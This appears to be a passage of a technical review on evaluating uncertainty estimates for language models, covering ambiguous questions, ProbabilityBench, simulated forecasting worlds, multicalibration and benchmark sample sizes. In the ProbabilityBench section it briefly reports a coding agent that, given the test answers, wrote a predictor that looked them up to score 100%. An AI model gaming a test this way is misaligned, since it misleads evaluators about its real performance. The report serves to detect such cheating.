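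The high-entropy result also applies to ensembles. Disagreement between an ensemble's members can't exceed the entropy of their averaged prediction, so strong disagreement guarantees high epistemic uncertainty.

None of this holds when several answers are valid. A model that outputs heat, fuel and oxygen about equally often has high entropy but almost no epistemic uncertainty, while one that always outputs "oxygen" has zero entropy but differs greatly from the true distribution. If each of three models in an ensemble puts all its probability on a different component, their disagreement is as high as possible, even though their averaged prediction nearly matches the true distribution.

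### One prediction, four possible truths

Tomov and colleagues also prove that no calculation on the model's distribution alone can recover its epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model gives four answers the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its uncertainty depends on which of these is the truth:

| True distribution | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
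| All four answers equally likely | 1.39 | 0.12 | 1.51 |
| Only the first answer is right | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Only the fourth answer is right | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The model's distribution is the same in every row, so any number calculated from it, such as its entropy or highest probability, is also the same and cannot rise from the first row to the last.

The general proof compares two possible true distributions for any prediction. If the true distribution equals the prediction, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If it instead puts all its probability on the answer the model considers least likely, the epistemic uncertainty is at least log *K*, where *K* is the number of possible answers, because the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/*K*.

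This result is about the worst case. Entropy can still be a good guide on a set of questions where only the last two kinds of truth occur, such as a dataset with one right answer per question. The proof also covers only scores calculated from the answer distribution. Other information might help, such as the words "name one" in the question or the model's internal activations.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about a question's ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty score tested. The trained predictors needed questions that people had already labelled as ambiguous, which many fields don't have.

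Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, accept the impossibility result and train classifiers with two separate uncertainty outputs, one predicting how much human labellers disagree and the other predicting the classifier's error. The correlation between the outputs fell to about zero, compared with above 0.7 for standard methods. However, the error target is still partly aleatoric. If labellers split 60 to 40 and the classifier correctly predicts 0.6, its prediction still differs by 0.4 or 0.6 from the single label used as the truth.

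### The test on questions with several answers

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer probabilities. They adapted MAQA and AmbigQA, which already listed several valid answers per question, and named the new versions MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. The work had four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question to ask for exactly one answer.
2. It also picked out a keyword, such as "fire triangle".
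3. A program searched English Wikipedia, cut into 65 million short passages, for those containing both the keyword and a valid answer.
4. Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage stated the fact, and the program counted the passages that passed.

The counts for heat, fuel and oxygen were 31, 32 and 25, which give probabilities of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For the question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, Elsa had a count of 188 and Anna 91, which give probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Tomov and colleagues dropped questions where any valid answer had a count of zero. That left 468 questions in MAQA\* and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*, with average entropies of 1.11 and 0.64.

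The study tested three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B), each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For each question, it sampled 30 answers, estimated the model's distribution and computed its divergence from the reference. It then scored each uncertainty estimation method by concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance, but concordance doesn't require marking answers right or wrong. For comparison, the study used TriviaQA, which has one right answer per question.

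Four of the seven methods use the model's answers: semantic entropy, SAR, the probability of the most likely answer, and iterative prompting, which puts a possible answer in the prompt and checks how much the model's answers change. Two are probes, one linear and one a small neural network. The last measures disagreement in an ensemble of the three models.

| Method | Gemma 3 12B base, TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* | Mean of six models, TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
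|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| SAR | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Neural network probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

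On average, ensemble disagreement is the best method on TriviaQA and the worst on MAQA\*, where it does no better than chance, while the linear probe is the worst on TriviaQA and the best on MAQA\*. The probes had an advantage because they learned from examples labelled with the true epistemic uncertainty. Even so, choosing a method by its TriviaQA result would have meant picking the worst one for MAQA\*.

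Tomov and colleagues describe the results on both ambiguous datasets as close to random. That description fits MAQA\* better than AmbigQA\*, where several methods reached 0.66 or 0.67 on the base versions of Gemma and Qwen. They also conclude that the models' activations contain no more information than the answer distribution, but their figures are less clear. When methods only had to separate questions with epistemic uncertainty above log 2 from those below it, a probe on Gemma scored 0.69 on MAQA\*, compared with 0.56 for semantic entropy. On AmbigQA\*, the probe scored 0.69 and semantic entropy 0.75.

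The scores also got worse as the true entropy rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many of them were negatively related to the model's error. When many answers are about equally likely, a model with low entropy must be missing most of them, so high entropy is a sign of a better prediction. A concordance of 0.55 over the whole dataset can therefore combine a positive relationship on some questions with a negative one on others, and an operator who doesn't know how ambiguous a question is can't tell how to interpret its score.

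Larger models widen the gap. These are the results for semantic entropy on four sizes of Gemma 3:

| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

A small model often hasn't learned any of the valid answers, so its outputs are guesses and its high entropy coincides with a real lack of knowledge. A large model has learned more of the valid answers and spreads its probability over them. Semantic entropy would seem to improve with every larger model if it were tested only on TriviaQA.

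A method can therefore score well on a suite of single-answer datasets and fail elsewhere. Adding more such datasets makes the average more precise, but they all test the method under the condition that makes entropy work. Adding one ambiguous dataset hardly helps. If semantic entropy scored 0.82 on each of nine single-answer datasets and 0.55 on a tenth like MAQA\*, its macro-average would still be 0.79. *Why Don't You Know?* found a similar weakness with ordinary marks and matched triplets, so the conclusion doesn't rest only on the Wikipedia counts.

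### Is text frequency the right reference?

The weakest part of the experiment is the assumption that an ideal model would give each answer in proportion to how often the fact appears in text. Tomov and colleagues argue that because language models learn from text, an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training data. They cite earlier findings that models' output probabilities on factual questions correlate with these frequencies. In their own data, the divergence was lower for facts that appeared more often.

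They also checked whether the results depended on Wikipedia or on the exact counts:

- Counts from RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training data, gave similar distributions. Semantic entropy on Gemma scored 0.55 on MAQA\* and 0.65 on AmbigQA\*, almost the same as with Wikipedia.
- Counts from the Pile, another large text collection, gave 0.53 and 0.60, although only 120 and 861 questions remained.
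- Treating the counts as noisy evidence lowered the scores further. Under the most cautious setting, semantic entropy scored 0.50 and 0.56.

The Wikipedia counts contain some errors. For example, a passage about a joke in the film *Airplane!* was accepted as evidence that Barbara Stanwyck was in the main cast of *The Big Valley*. But the checks make it unlikely that counting errors explain the results.

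All three sources assume that frequency is the right target, so they don't show that it is. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. There is no obvious reason why a good assistant should name Elsa twice as often as Anna. In their own example of type 2 diabetes drugs, how often people write about a drug is a poor guide to how often a doctor should prescribe it.

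Splitting the divergence once more shows how much depends on this. Let *V* be the total probability that the model gives to valid answers, and *p<sub>V</sub>* its distribution over those answers, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=-\log V+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_V).$$

The first term depends on how often the model gives an invalid answer, and calculating it requires only a list of valid answers. The second depends on the proportions in which the model gives the valid answers, so it relies entirely on the reference frequencies.

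The model that always says "oxygen" has an epistemic uncertainty of about 2.2, because Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to valid answers that never appear in the samples. A model that assigned 11% probability to the right answer to a trivia question would have the same value. But the "oxygen" model is always right, and all of its 2.2 comes from the second term. A user who wants one component of the fire triangle has no reason to doubt its answer.

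This matters most for the models that people use. Tomov and colleagues found that the instruction-following versions usually gave the same answer every time, even to questions with several valid answers. For those models, the reference partly measures a failure to vary the answer, which few users would regard as a fault. Rescoring all the methods against the first term alone would help test the objection about frequency, which would be much weaker if semantic entropy still failed.

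The objection does not affect the impossibility proof, which holds for any choice of true distribution. The size of the failure in the experiment, however, depends on text frequency.

The correct probabilities are less disputed for questions about chance. *Certain but not Probable?*, by Toney and Wails, compares models' token probabilities with the theoretical probabilities of the outcomes. For example, a model should assign one sixth to each face of a fair die. But such questions are a small share of what people ask.

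### Exact probabilities in simulated worlds

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) takes its reference probabilities from three invented worlds, so it doesn't need to estimate them. In these worlds, a model reads a short memo and gives the probability that a conference will accept a paper, that an AI worker has leaked a secret, or that a company will default on its debt.

A program first draws a complete hidden state *Z*, which determines the outcome *Y*. The memo reveals only part of that state. The exact probability is the share of the matching states, weighted by how likely they are, that lead to the outcome:

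$$P(Y=1\mid\text{memo})=\frac{\sum_{z\ \text{matching the memo, with}\ Y=1}P(z)}{\sum_{z\ \text{matching the memo}}P(z)}.$$

The leak world has the simplest calculation. An AI worker knows a secret letter and files reports under a random 16-letter code. Half the time, it hides the secret by writing it at a position that depends on the type of report. In one memo, the secret lies somewhere between *a* and *h*, and the letter at the relevant position is *h*. If the worker leaked the secret, the chance of seeing *h* there was 1/8. If it didn't, the chance was 1/26. Leaking and not leaking were equally likely beforehand, so

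$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{memo})=\frac{1/8}{1/8+1/26}=\frac{26}{34}\approx0.765.$$

The memo doesn't explain where the worker hides the letter, so models have to infer the rule from other memos whose outcomes they see. In the other two worlds, the outcome depends on a weighted combination of factors, such as a paper's novelty or a company's cash flow, plus a random adjustment that no memo reveals. A fixed phrase expresses each visible fact, so the memo contains exactly the information used in the calculation.

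The score is the divergence of the model's probability from the exact one, averaged over the memos, and lower is better. Using the exact probability keeps chance in individual outcomes from affecting the score. In the example, an overconfident model that reports 0.90 has a divergence of 0.08, while one that reports 0.765 has zero. On an ordinary benchmark with one recorded outcome, the overconfident model would get the better log loss whenever a leak had occurred, which is 76.5% of the time.

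Evaluators can also use known probabilities to detect cheating. Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent the test answers and asked it to write a program that predicted defaults. One program looked up the answers and got 100% right, although the highest expected accuracy possible from the memos was 97.5%. The program's expected accuracy, calculated from the exact probabilities, was only 96.1%.

#### Sixteen models

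Dai and colleagues compared eight text-generating models with eight "decision models", which return a probability without writing any text. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes, then judged 900 new ones in each world. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Dai and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

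The models' ranking also depended on the number of examples. On peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna had a lower average divergence than the decision model Jev with no examples (0.199 against 0.248), but a higher one with 50 (0.411 against 0.203). The published entropies imply that always reporting the overall acceptance rate, 24.1%, would give a divergence of about 0.36. With 50 examples, Luna therefore did worse than this constant prediction, although its results varied a lot between runs.

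If a model reports a probability of exactly zero for something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. Dai and colleagues therefore raise any reported probability below 0.001 to 0.001 and lower any above 0.999 to 0.999. In the 16-model comparison, this changed 1,149 of 42,300 probabilities. DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 731 of those, so its score depends partly on the choice of limits.

ProbabilityBench measures how large a model's divergence is, whereas Tomov and colleagues used MAQA\* to test whether an uncertainty score can identify the questions where the divergence is large. A model could do well on ProbabilityBench even if its uncertainty scores failed to identify the few memos where its probabilities were far off. The benchmark's exact probabilities could also be used to test for this.

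#### A perfect forecaster with a positive error

Dai and colleagues also used the known probabilities to check the metrics, including multicalibration error. A forecaster is multicalibrated if its probabilities match the outcomes within each of a set of listed groups, such as theoretical papers or companies in one sector. Multicalibration error is usually estimated as the largest gap between forecasts and outcomes across all combinations of group and confidence bin, with more weight given to combinations that contain more forecasts.

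The true probabilities are multicalibrated, so their actual error is zero. Yet Dai and colleagues estimated a positive error at every sample size, in both worlds where they ran the test. Chance alone explains this. If someone correctly forecasts a 50% chance of heads on each of ten tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average. With 20 groups of ten tosses, the largest gap will be at least 30 points about 90% of the time. ProbabilityBench searches more than 450 combinations in each world, although it gives the small ones less weight.

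The estimates moved toward zero as the samples grew, and they still separated a fitted model from a constant forecast. But a positive value alone doesn't show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Designers should also report the value a perfect forecaster would get on the same number of questions. This baseline matters in any search for poorly calibrated subgroups.

### Exactness against realism

ProbabilityBench's precision comes from rules that its designers made up. A paper's score has to reach 11.5, for example, and novelty counts for more in theoretical papers than in applied ones. A model that knows a lot about real peer review must set some of that knowledge aside and learn the invented weights from 25 examples. A high divergence could therefore mean that the model misjudges its own uncertainty or only that it failed to work out the rule. The fixed phrases also make the memos easier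 to read than real reports, which may be vague or contradict themselves.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) accept slightly less exact probabilities in order to use richer simulated worlds. They pause a simulation, describe its state to a model and ask what will happen. Then they run the simulation forward 1,000 times with different random seeds and use the share of runs in which an event occurs as its probability. For an event with a true probability of 1.5%, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The score for most yes-or-no questions is the squared difference between the forecast and the estimated probability.

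The repeated runs let researchers study rare events, which real data seldom contain enough of. In a city-building game, Lee and colleagues asked 24 models about 940 events with probabilities of at most 5%. The average true probability was 1.5%, but every model overestimated it, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%.

They also found that a failure seen in a simulation can recur in real data. In a strategy game, they asked models for a value that the outcome should exceed only a quarter of the time. When the models forecast 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded that value 55.8% of the time on average. Models also set such values too low when forecasting historical measles cases in the United States. This is encouraging, but it covers only one failure in one real setting.

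The choice of world still matters as much as the choice of dataset does in an ordinary benchmark. For questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, models' general ability correlated strongly with the quality of their forecasts in the city game (a rank correlation of 0.80) but only weakly in the strategy game (0.18). In the city game, 17 of the 24 models beat a simple forecast based on how often similar events happened in other cities, but none beat the equivalent forecast in the strategy game. Exact or nearly exact probabilities make each of these results more trustworthy, but they don't show which game better represents the questions that users ask.

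## Finding hidden failures and dividing a limited number of questions

Matched questions and simulated worlds test for failures that designers already suspect. A model can also fail on a kind of question that nobody thought to analyze separately, and an average can hide that failure completely. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every question but gets 95% of one half right and 65% of the other. Its confidence is off by 15 points on each half, but the pooled ECE is 0 because the errors cancel, as the agent's early and late errors did.

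Computing ECE on each half and averaging the results would give 0.15, but only designers who already know where to divide the questions can do that. The Brier score is 0.160, compared with 0.1375 for a model that reports 95% confidence on the easier half and 65% on the harder half. But a designer who sees only the 0.160 can't tell that better confidence estimates were possible.

Errors cancel like this in real data. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimated the chance that each answer by Qwen3-8B was right, and adjusted the estimates until they were calibrated within each topic. They then looked at test answers about computer security with estimates between 70% and 80%, and split them by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers:

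| Answers | Number | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| The rest | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The first two counts follow from the published percentages. Fedorova and her co-authors chose this case as an illustration, and 34 answers is a small sample, but a 41-point gap in accuracy is hard to attribute to chance.

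### Calibration within every listed group

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in every listed group *g* at each confidence level *v*:

$$P(\text{right}\mid \text{confidence}=v,\ g)=v.$$

The groups may overlap, so a question about medical regulations can count as both medicine and law. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) explains why language models need this stricter standard. Confidence scores that are calibrated on average could still be too high for academic citations and too low for US state capitals.

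A common algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by how many answers it contains. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, then repeats until the remaining errors are small. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of answers it changes times the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. In the example with two halves, each of the two corrections lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.15², or 0.01125, and together they lower it from 0.160 to 0.1375.

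The standard is looser for small groups. The definition that Fedorova and colleagues use allows a group with 1% of the answers to have ten times the squared calibration error of a group with 10%. This makes statistical sense because estimates for small groups are noisy, but it gives the least protection on rare topics, some of which may be dangerous.

The choice of groups also matters. On four datasets, adding groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. Multicalibrating the computer-security estimates by topic still left a large failure hidden because the list of groups did not include the relevant one.

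### Finding regions that nobody listed

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such regions without a list. Their May 2026 method starts from the gap between each answer's mark *y<sub>i</sub>* (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and its confidence *f<sub>i</sub>*. A small neural network takes the language model's internal representation of each question and places the question on a map. The miscalibration at a question *x* is then the average gap among nearby training questions:

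$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,(y_i-f_i)}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)},$$

where the weight *K* is larger for questions that lie closer together on the map. A negative value means overconfidence and a positive value means underconfidence.

Training arranges the map to maximize the average of the squares of these values. If overconfident and underconfident questions lie side by side, their gaps cancel and the local averages stay near zero, so training separates the two kinds. A penalty prevents the network from isolating single questions, because a question on its own would always show a large gap when its mark can only be 0 or 1. In an artificial dataset with three clusters whose errors cancelled overall, the estimated miscalibration correlated at 0.95 with the true values.

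Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, on four datasets. Three are multiple-choice tests, and in the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two replies people preferred. For each of the 48 model-dataset pairs, they learned the map on 80% of the data, chose its settings on another 10%, and measured calibration on the last 10%. They defined two slices of questions, one with estimated overconfidence above 5 points and one with estimated underconfidence above 5 points. They mainly report how much the calibration error on the worse slice exceeds the error on the whole test set, using a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins.

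This gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 pairs. The largest, 0.132, was for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, and 13 of the 18 were on HH-RLHF or MMLU. Many of the other pairs had gaps close to zero, so hidden miscalibration is common in these results but far from universal.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three sets of figures for the size of the worst slices, and these can't all describe the same slices. They report that the worst slice contained 41% of the test questions on average across the 18 pairs, and elsewhere a median of 49.8%, but their results for individual pairs range from 0.7% to 48.3% and average about 26%. Many of the slices are large by any of these measures, but the smallest contains only about eight questions, too few for a useful estimate of calibration.

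#### Checking the regions against chance

To see what the method would find by chance, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the marks in the training and validation data and repeated the whole procedure. They did this 20 times for each of six pairs:

| Dataset | Model | Gap, real marks | Mean gap, shuffled marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
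| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real gap was larger every time, which is good evidence for these six. Runs with different random seeds also produced similar maps, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.98. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose the six because they had already shown moderate or strong variation, and the other 12 pairs with large gaps were not checked this way. For Qwen3-8B, shuffled marks alone produced an average gap above 0.06, so a gap above that threshold is not enough to show that a region is real.

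Shuffling may also be a harsher test than it seems, because the shuffled runs can find slices that differ in confidence. A question answered with 95% confidence still looks overconfident when its mark is drawn at random. Some of these slices may really be miscalibrated.

The method finds where confidence fails but doesn't explain why. On MMLU-Pro, the regions for Qwen3-8B span subjects such as law and physics. Such a region is not yet an uncertainty regime, because nobody has identified the source of the uncertainty. Designers could read its questions, guess at a source, and write matched versions to test the guess.

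#### Confident errors in a small slice

A user may care less about average calibration than about errors made with high confidence. *FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, July 2026) measured how many of these errors a reviewer could find by checking a fifth of the predictions. It used classifiers for tabular data instead of language models and counted an error as confident if the classifier's confidence was at least 90%. On three of seven datasets, the paper's best ranking of predictions put 67% to 74% of the confident errors in the fifth to be checked, compared with 11% to 31% for the best existing ranking. On two others, an existing ranking did better.

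The full ranking combines confidence with how well nearby training examples support a prediction and how stable the prediction is under small changes. On the three successful datasets, it captured 72% on average, while a version using only confidence and two quantities calculated from it captured 80%. The errors may therefore lie mostly in a band of confidence values, perhaps just above 90%, rather than among unusual inputs. Finding that band would still help a reviewer, but it would not reveal a hidden kind of question.

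### Searching on one half and testing on the other

A designer who searches many slices will find apparent failures even if the model has none, as with the perfect forecaster's multicalibration error. If a model is perfectly calibrated at 80% confidence and the designer examines 200 separate slices of 100 questions each, the model will on average look overconfident by 11 or 12 percentage points in the worst slice.

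The remedy is to search for slices in one half of the data and test them in the other. If a slice looked bad only by chance, its expected gap in the second half is zero. With 100 new questions in the slice, a gap of more than about 8 points in either direction would occur 5% of the time. A designer who tests ten such slices has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so each slice should have to exceed a stricter threshold of about 11 points.

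Movahhedrad and colleagues found that changing the datasets' shares could reverse the order of two methods, and most of these reversals passed such a test. In the first half of the data, 419 pairs of methods changed order under some mix of datasets, and 390 of those reversals recurred at the same mix in the second half.

### What 6,000 questions can measure

Splitting the data makes every slice smaller, so the number of questions limits how many failures a benchmark can detect. For AUROC, a formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error. With *n<sub>W</sub>* wrong answers, *n<sub>R</sub>* right answers and an AUROC of *A*, it is

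$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_W-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_R-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_W\,n_R},$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

Here *Q*<sub>1</sub> approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty scores than one random right answer. *Q*<sub>2</sub> approximates the chance that one random wrong answer has a higher score than both of two random right answers. The 95% margin of error is ±1.96 standard errors.

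If the AUROC is 0.8 and half the answers are wrong, a budget of 6,000 questions gives these margins:

| Division | Questions per cell | Margin per cell |
|---|---|---|
| One pool | 6,000 | 0.011 |
| 12 cells | 500 | 0.039 |
| 50 cells | 120 | 0.080 |

Dividing the questions barely affects the precision of the average. The mean of the 12 AUROCs again has a margin of 0.011, because the errors in separate cells partly cancel. The result for any single cell is less precise. If the true AUROC is 0.80 in all 50 small cells, the lowest measured value will still be about 0.71 on average, and a reader looking for the method's weak spot would probably mistake that chance result for a real weakness.

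Strong models make the problem worse because they give few wrong answers. If only 10% of the answers are wrong, a cell of 500 questions has a margin of 0.076, nearly as wide as a cell of 120 questions with half the answers wrong. Getting back to 0.039 would take about 1,900 questions. Designers should therefore choose the number of questions based on the smaller group of answers, whether right or wrong. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) uses a rougher and more cautious rule that the standard error is at most about 1/(2√*N*), where *N* is the size of the smaller group. With 150 cases in that group, the limit is 0.041.

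### Comparing methods on the same questions

Most benchmarks compare methods, and that can take fewer questions than measuring each method's AUROC precisely. If two methods score the same answers, a lucky sample tends to raise both AUROCs, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the luck. With *ρ* for the correlation between the two sampling errors, the standard error of the difference is

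$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}.$$

With 500 questions per method and the same assumptions as before, the margin for the difference is 0.055 if the methods are tested on different questions. If they are tested on the same questions, it falls to 0.039 when *ρ* is 0.5 and to 0.025 when *ρ* is 0.8. Reaching 0.025 with different questions would take 2,500 per method. Using the same questions helps most when the methods are similar, such as two scores based on token probabilities. It probably helps less for methods as different as semantic entropy and P(True), which had few of their most uncertain questions in common in Chen and colleagues' test.

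Pairing requires that the methods answer exactly the same questions. *Pinocchio* (2026) compares a new method with most of its rivals on 1,953 shared questions, using DeLong's test, which accounts for the correlation between their results. Two rivals ran on only 1,376 of those questions, so the paper excludes them from its claims of statistical significance. The new method led the best of the remaining rivals by 0.214, a gap so large that pairing hardly mattered. Pairing helps more with the gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 that often separate leading methods.

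Testing a claim about models in general properly requires more models, and adding questions doesn't help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compares methods on requests to use software tools, taking one AUROC difference from each of eight models. With eight differences, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.008, which requires all eight to favor the same method. The best single-answer method had a higher median AUROC than the best sampling method on all ten sets of tasks, but the lead was significant on only two.

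### Three ways to spend the budget

A designer with 6,000 questions could divide them among many datasets, a few isolated regimes, or a grid that tests each regime within each task. These are the margins if half the answers are wrong and the AUROC is 0.8 everywhere:

| Layout | Division | Margin per cell | Margin for averages | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many datasets | 12 datasets of 500 | 0.039 | 0.011 overall | The method ranks errors well on average over these tasks |
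| Few regimes | 3 regimes of 2,000 | 0.019 | 0.011 overall | The method works in each regime, for one kind of task |
| Grid | 4 tasks × 3 regimes, 500 per cell | 0.039 | 0.019 per regime, 0.022 per task | The method works in each regime, averaged over four tasks |

#### Many datasets

Spreading the questions over many datasets is the best way to test the claim about average ranking, especially if users will bring new tasks. Suppose a method's true AUROC varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the datasets are a random sample of those tasks. The estimate of its average AUROC over all such tasks then has a margin of error of 0.058 with three datasets of 2,000 questions, 0.030 with 12 datasets of 500, and 0.018 with 50 datasets of 120. However, results on individual datasets are least precise with the 50-dataset division.

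Health records provide some evidence on how well average rankings predict rankings on other tasks. Pollet and McDermott compared 12 prediction algorithms on two hospital datasets, each with a set of clinical tasks and a set of randomly generated ones. Between any two of these four sets, average performance ranked 76% to 92% of the pairs of algorithms in the same order. On single clinical tasks, 15% to 17% of the comparisons reversed the order given by the average for that set. Some of those reversals are probably noise, because a clinical task could have as few as 40 cases in its smaller group. Uncertainty estimation methods may behave differently from these algorithms, but the pattern fits the LM-Polygraph results, where the method with the best average was often not the best for a given task.

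#### Few isolated regimes

Concentrating on three regimes halves the margin per cell and allows a test of the every-regime claim, at least for those three. *Why Don't You Know?* uses this layout, with 539 questions in each version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method with the highest AUROC was Semantic Density on single-answer questions (0.872), Monte Carlo sequence entropy on questions with several answers (0.814), and a third method when all three versions were combined (0.788).

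The model got 31% of the single-answer questions wrong, so the formula gives each AUROC there a margin of about 0.04. Semantic Density's lead of 0.066 over Monte Carlo sequence entropy on those questions is probably real, since both methods scored the same answers. In the combined set, the leader was 0.003 ahead of Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which is far too little to choose between them.

#### A grid of tasks and regimes

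Averaging a regime's four cells in the grid gives a margin of 0.019, the same as using 2,000 questions on that regime in a single task, but covers four tasks instead of one. If a source of uncertainty affects the tasks in similar ways, the grid is the better choice.

The grid is less suited to measuring how an effect differs between subjects. Testing whether ambiguity does more damage in medicine than in law, for example, requires comparing two differences, each between an ambiguous cell and a clear one. With independent cells the margin is 0.078, so the grid would miss most moderate effects. Averaging over tasks could also hide a failure that occurs in only one of them. Some cells will be hard to fill because requests with many valid answers produce few wrong ones, and because people have to check matched questions separately for each subject.

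None of these layouts can provide a guarantee that covers every possible mix of tasks. In simulations, Movahhedrad and colleagues tested how often they could prove the reversal between methods A and C in the earlier three-dataset example, where C leads by 0.04 when the datasets are weighted equally. The proof had to hold for any mix the analyst might pick after seeing the data. They succeeded in 32 of 500 trials with 8,000 questions per dataset, and in all 500 with 32,000.

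#### Keeping some questions back

A designer who doesn't know which regimes matter could divide the questions between two stages. The first might use 2,400 questions, 200 from each of 12 datasets, with a margin of about 0.06 per dataset. The second would use the remaining 3,600 questions, all new, on the three datasets where the method seemed weakest, with a margin of 0.025 on each. Because these questions are new, choosing the weakest datasets can't bias the second-stage results. The second stage could instead use matched questions to test a suspected source of uncertainty. Two stages are probably the best use of a limited number of questions when there is no strong reason to suspect a particular failure, although they can still miss a weakness that the first stage was too noisy to show.

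Supporting the self-knowledge claim requires a control, however the questions are divided. One control is to predict one model's errors from another model's uncertainty scores, which requires no extra questions. Another is to use exact answer probabilities, like those in *ProbabilityBench*.

### Choosing a method from its profile

Results for separate regimes are most useful if they help someone choose a method for a new task. Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, propose a way to do this by estimating four sources of uncertainty. A model rephrases a question several times, clarifies each version, answers it, and then checks its answer. Each step provides an estimate:

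- Surface-form uncertainty is how much the wording changes when the model rephrases the question.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is how much the meaning changes when the model clarifies it.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the checked answers.
- Operational uncertainty is how much the distribution of answers changes after checking, which should reflect slips such as arithmetic mistakes.

A task's profile consists of its average value for each source. A method's profile measures how strongly its uncertainty scores depend on each source, using mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated. Guo and colleagues rescale both profiles and, without needing to mark any answers, recommend the method whose profile is closest in direction to the task's.

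Guo and colleagues tested the approach on eight methods, four datasets and five small open models. They scored each ranking of the methods with NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives more weight to the top places. Ranking by profile scored 0.966 on average, compared with 0.931 for a random order and 0.831 for the worst possible one. This is about halfway from a random order to a perfect one. Someone choosing a method would be unlikely to pick at random, so a fairer baseline would be the method with the best average on the other datasets, but they don't report that comparison.

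The profiles are also uncertain. The ambiguity estimate had AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.53 for identifying questions that the models often got wrong. It may still measure ambiguity, since the test datasets contain few ambiguous questions, but these results give no evidence that it does. With only 150 questions per dataset and half of them counted as wrong, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of 0.07, so even the "correct" order of the methods is doubtful.

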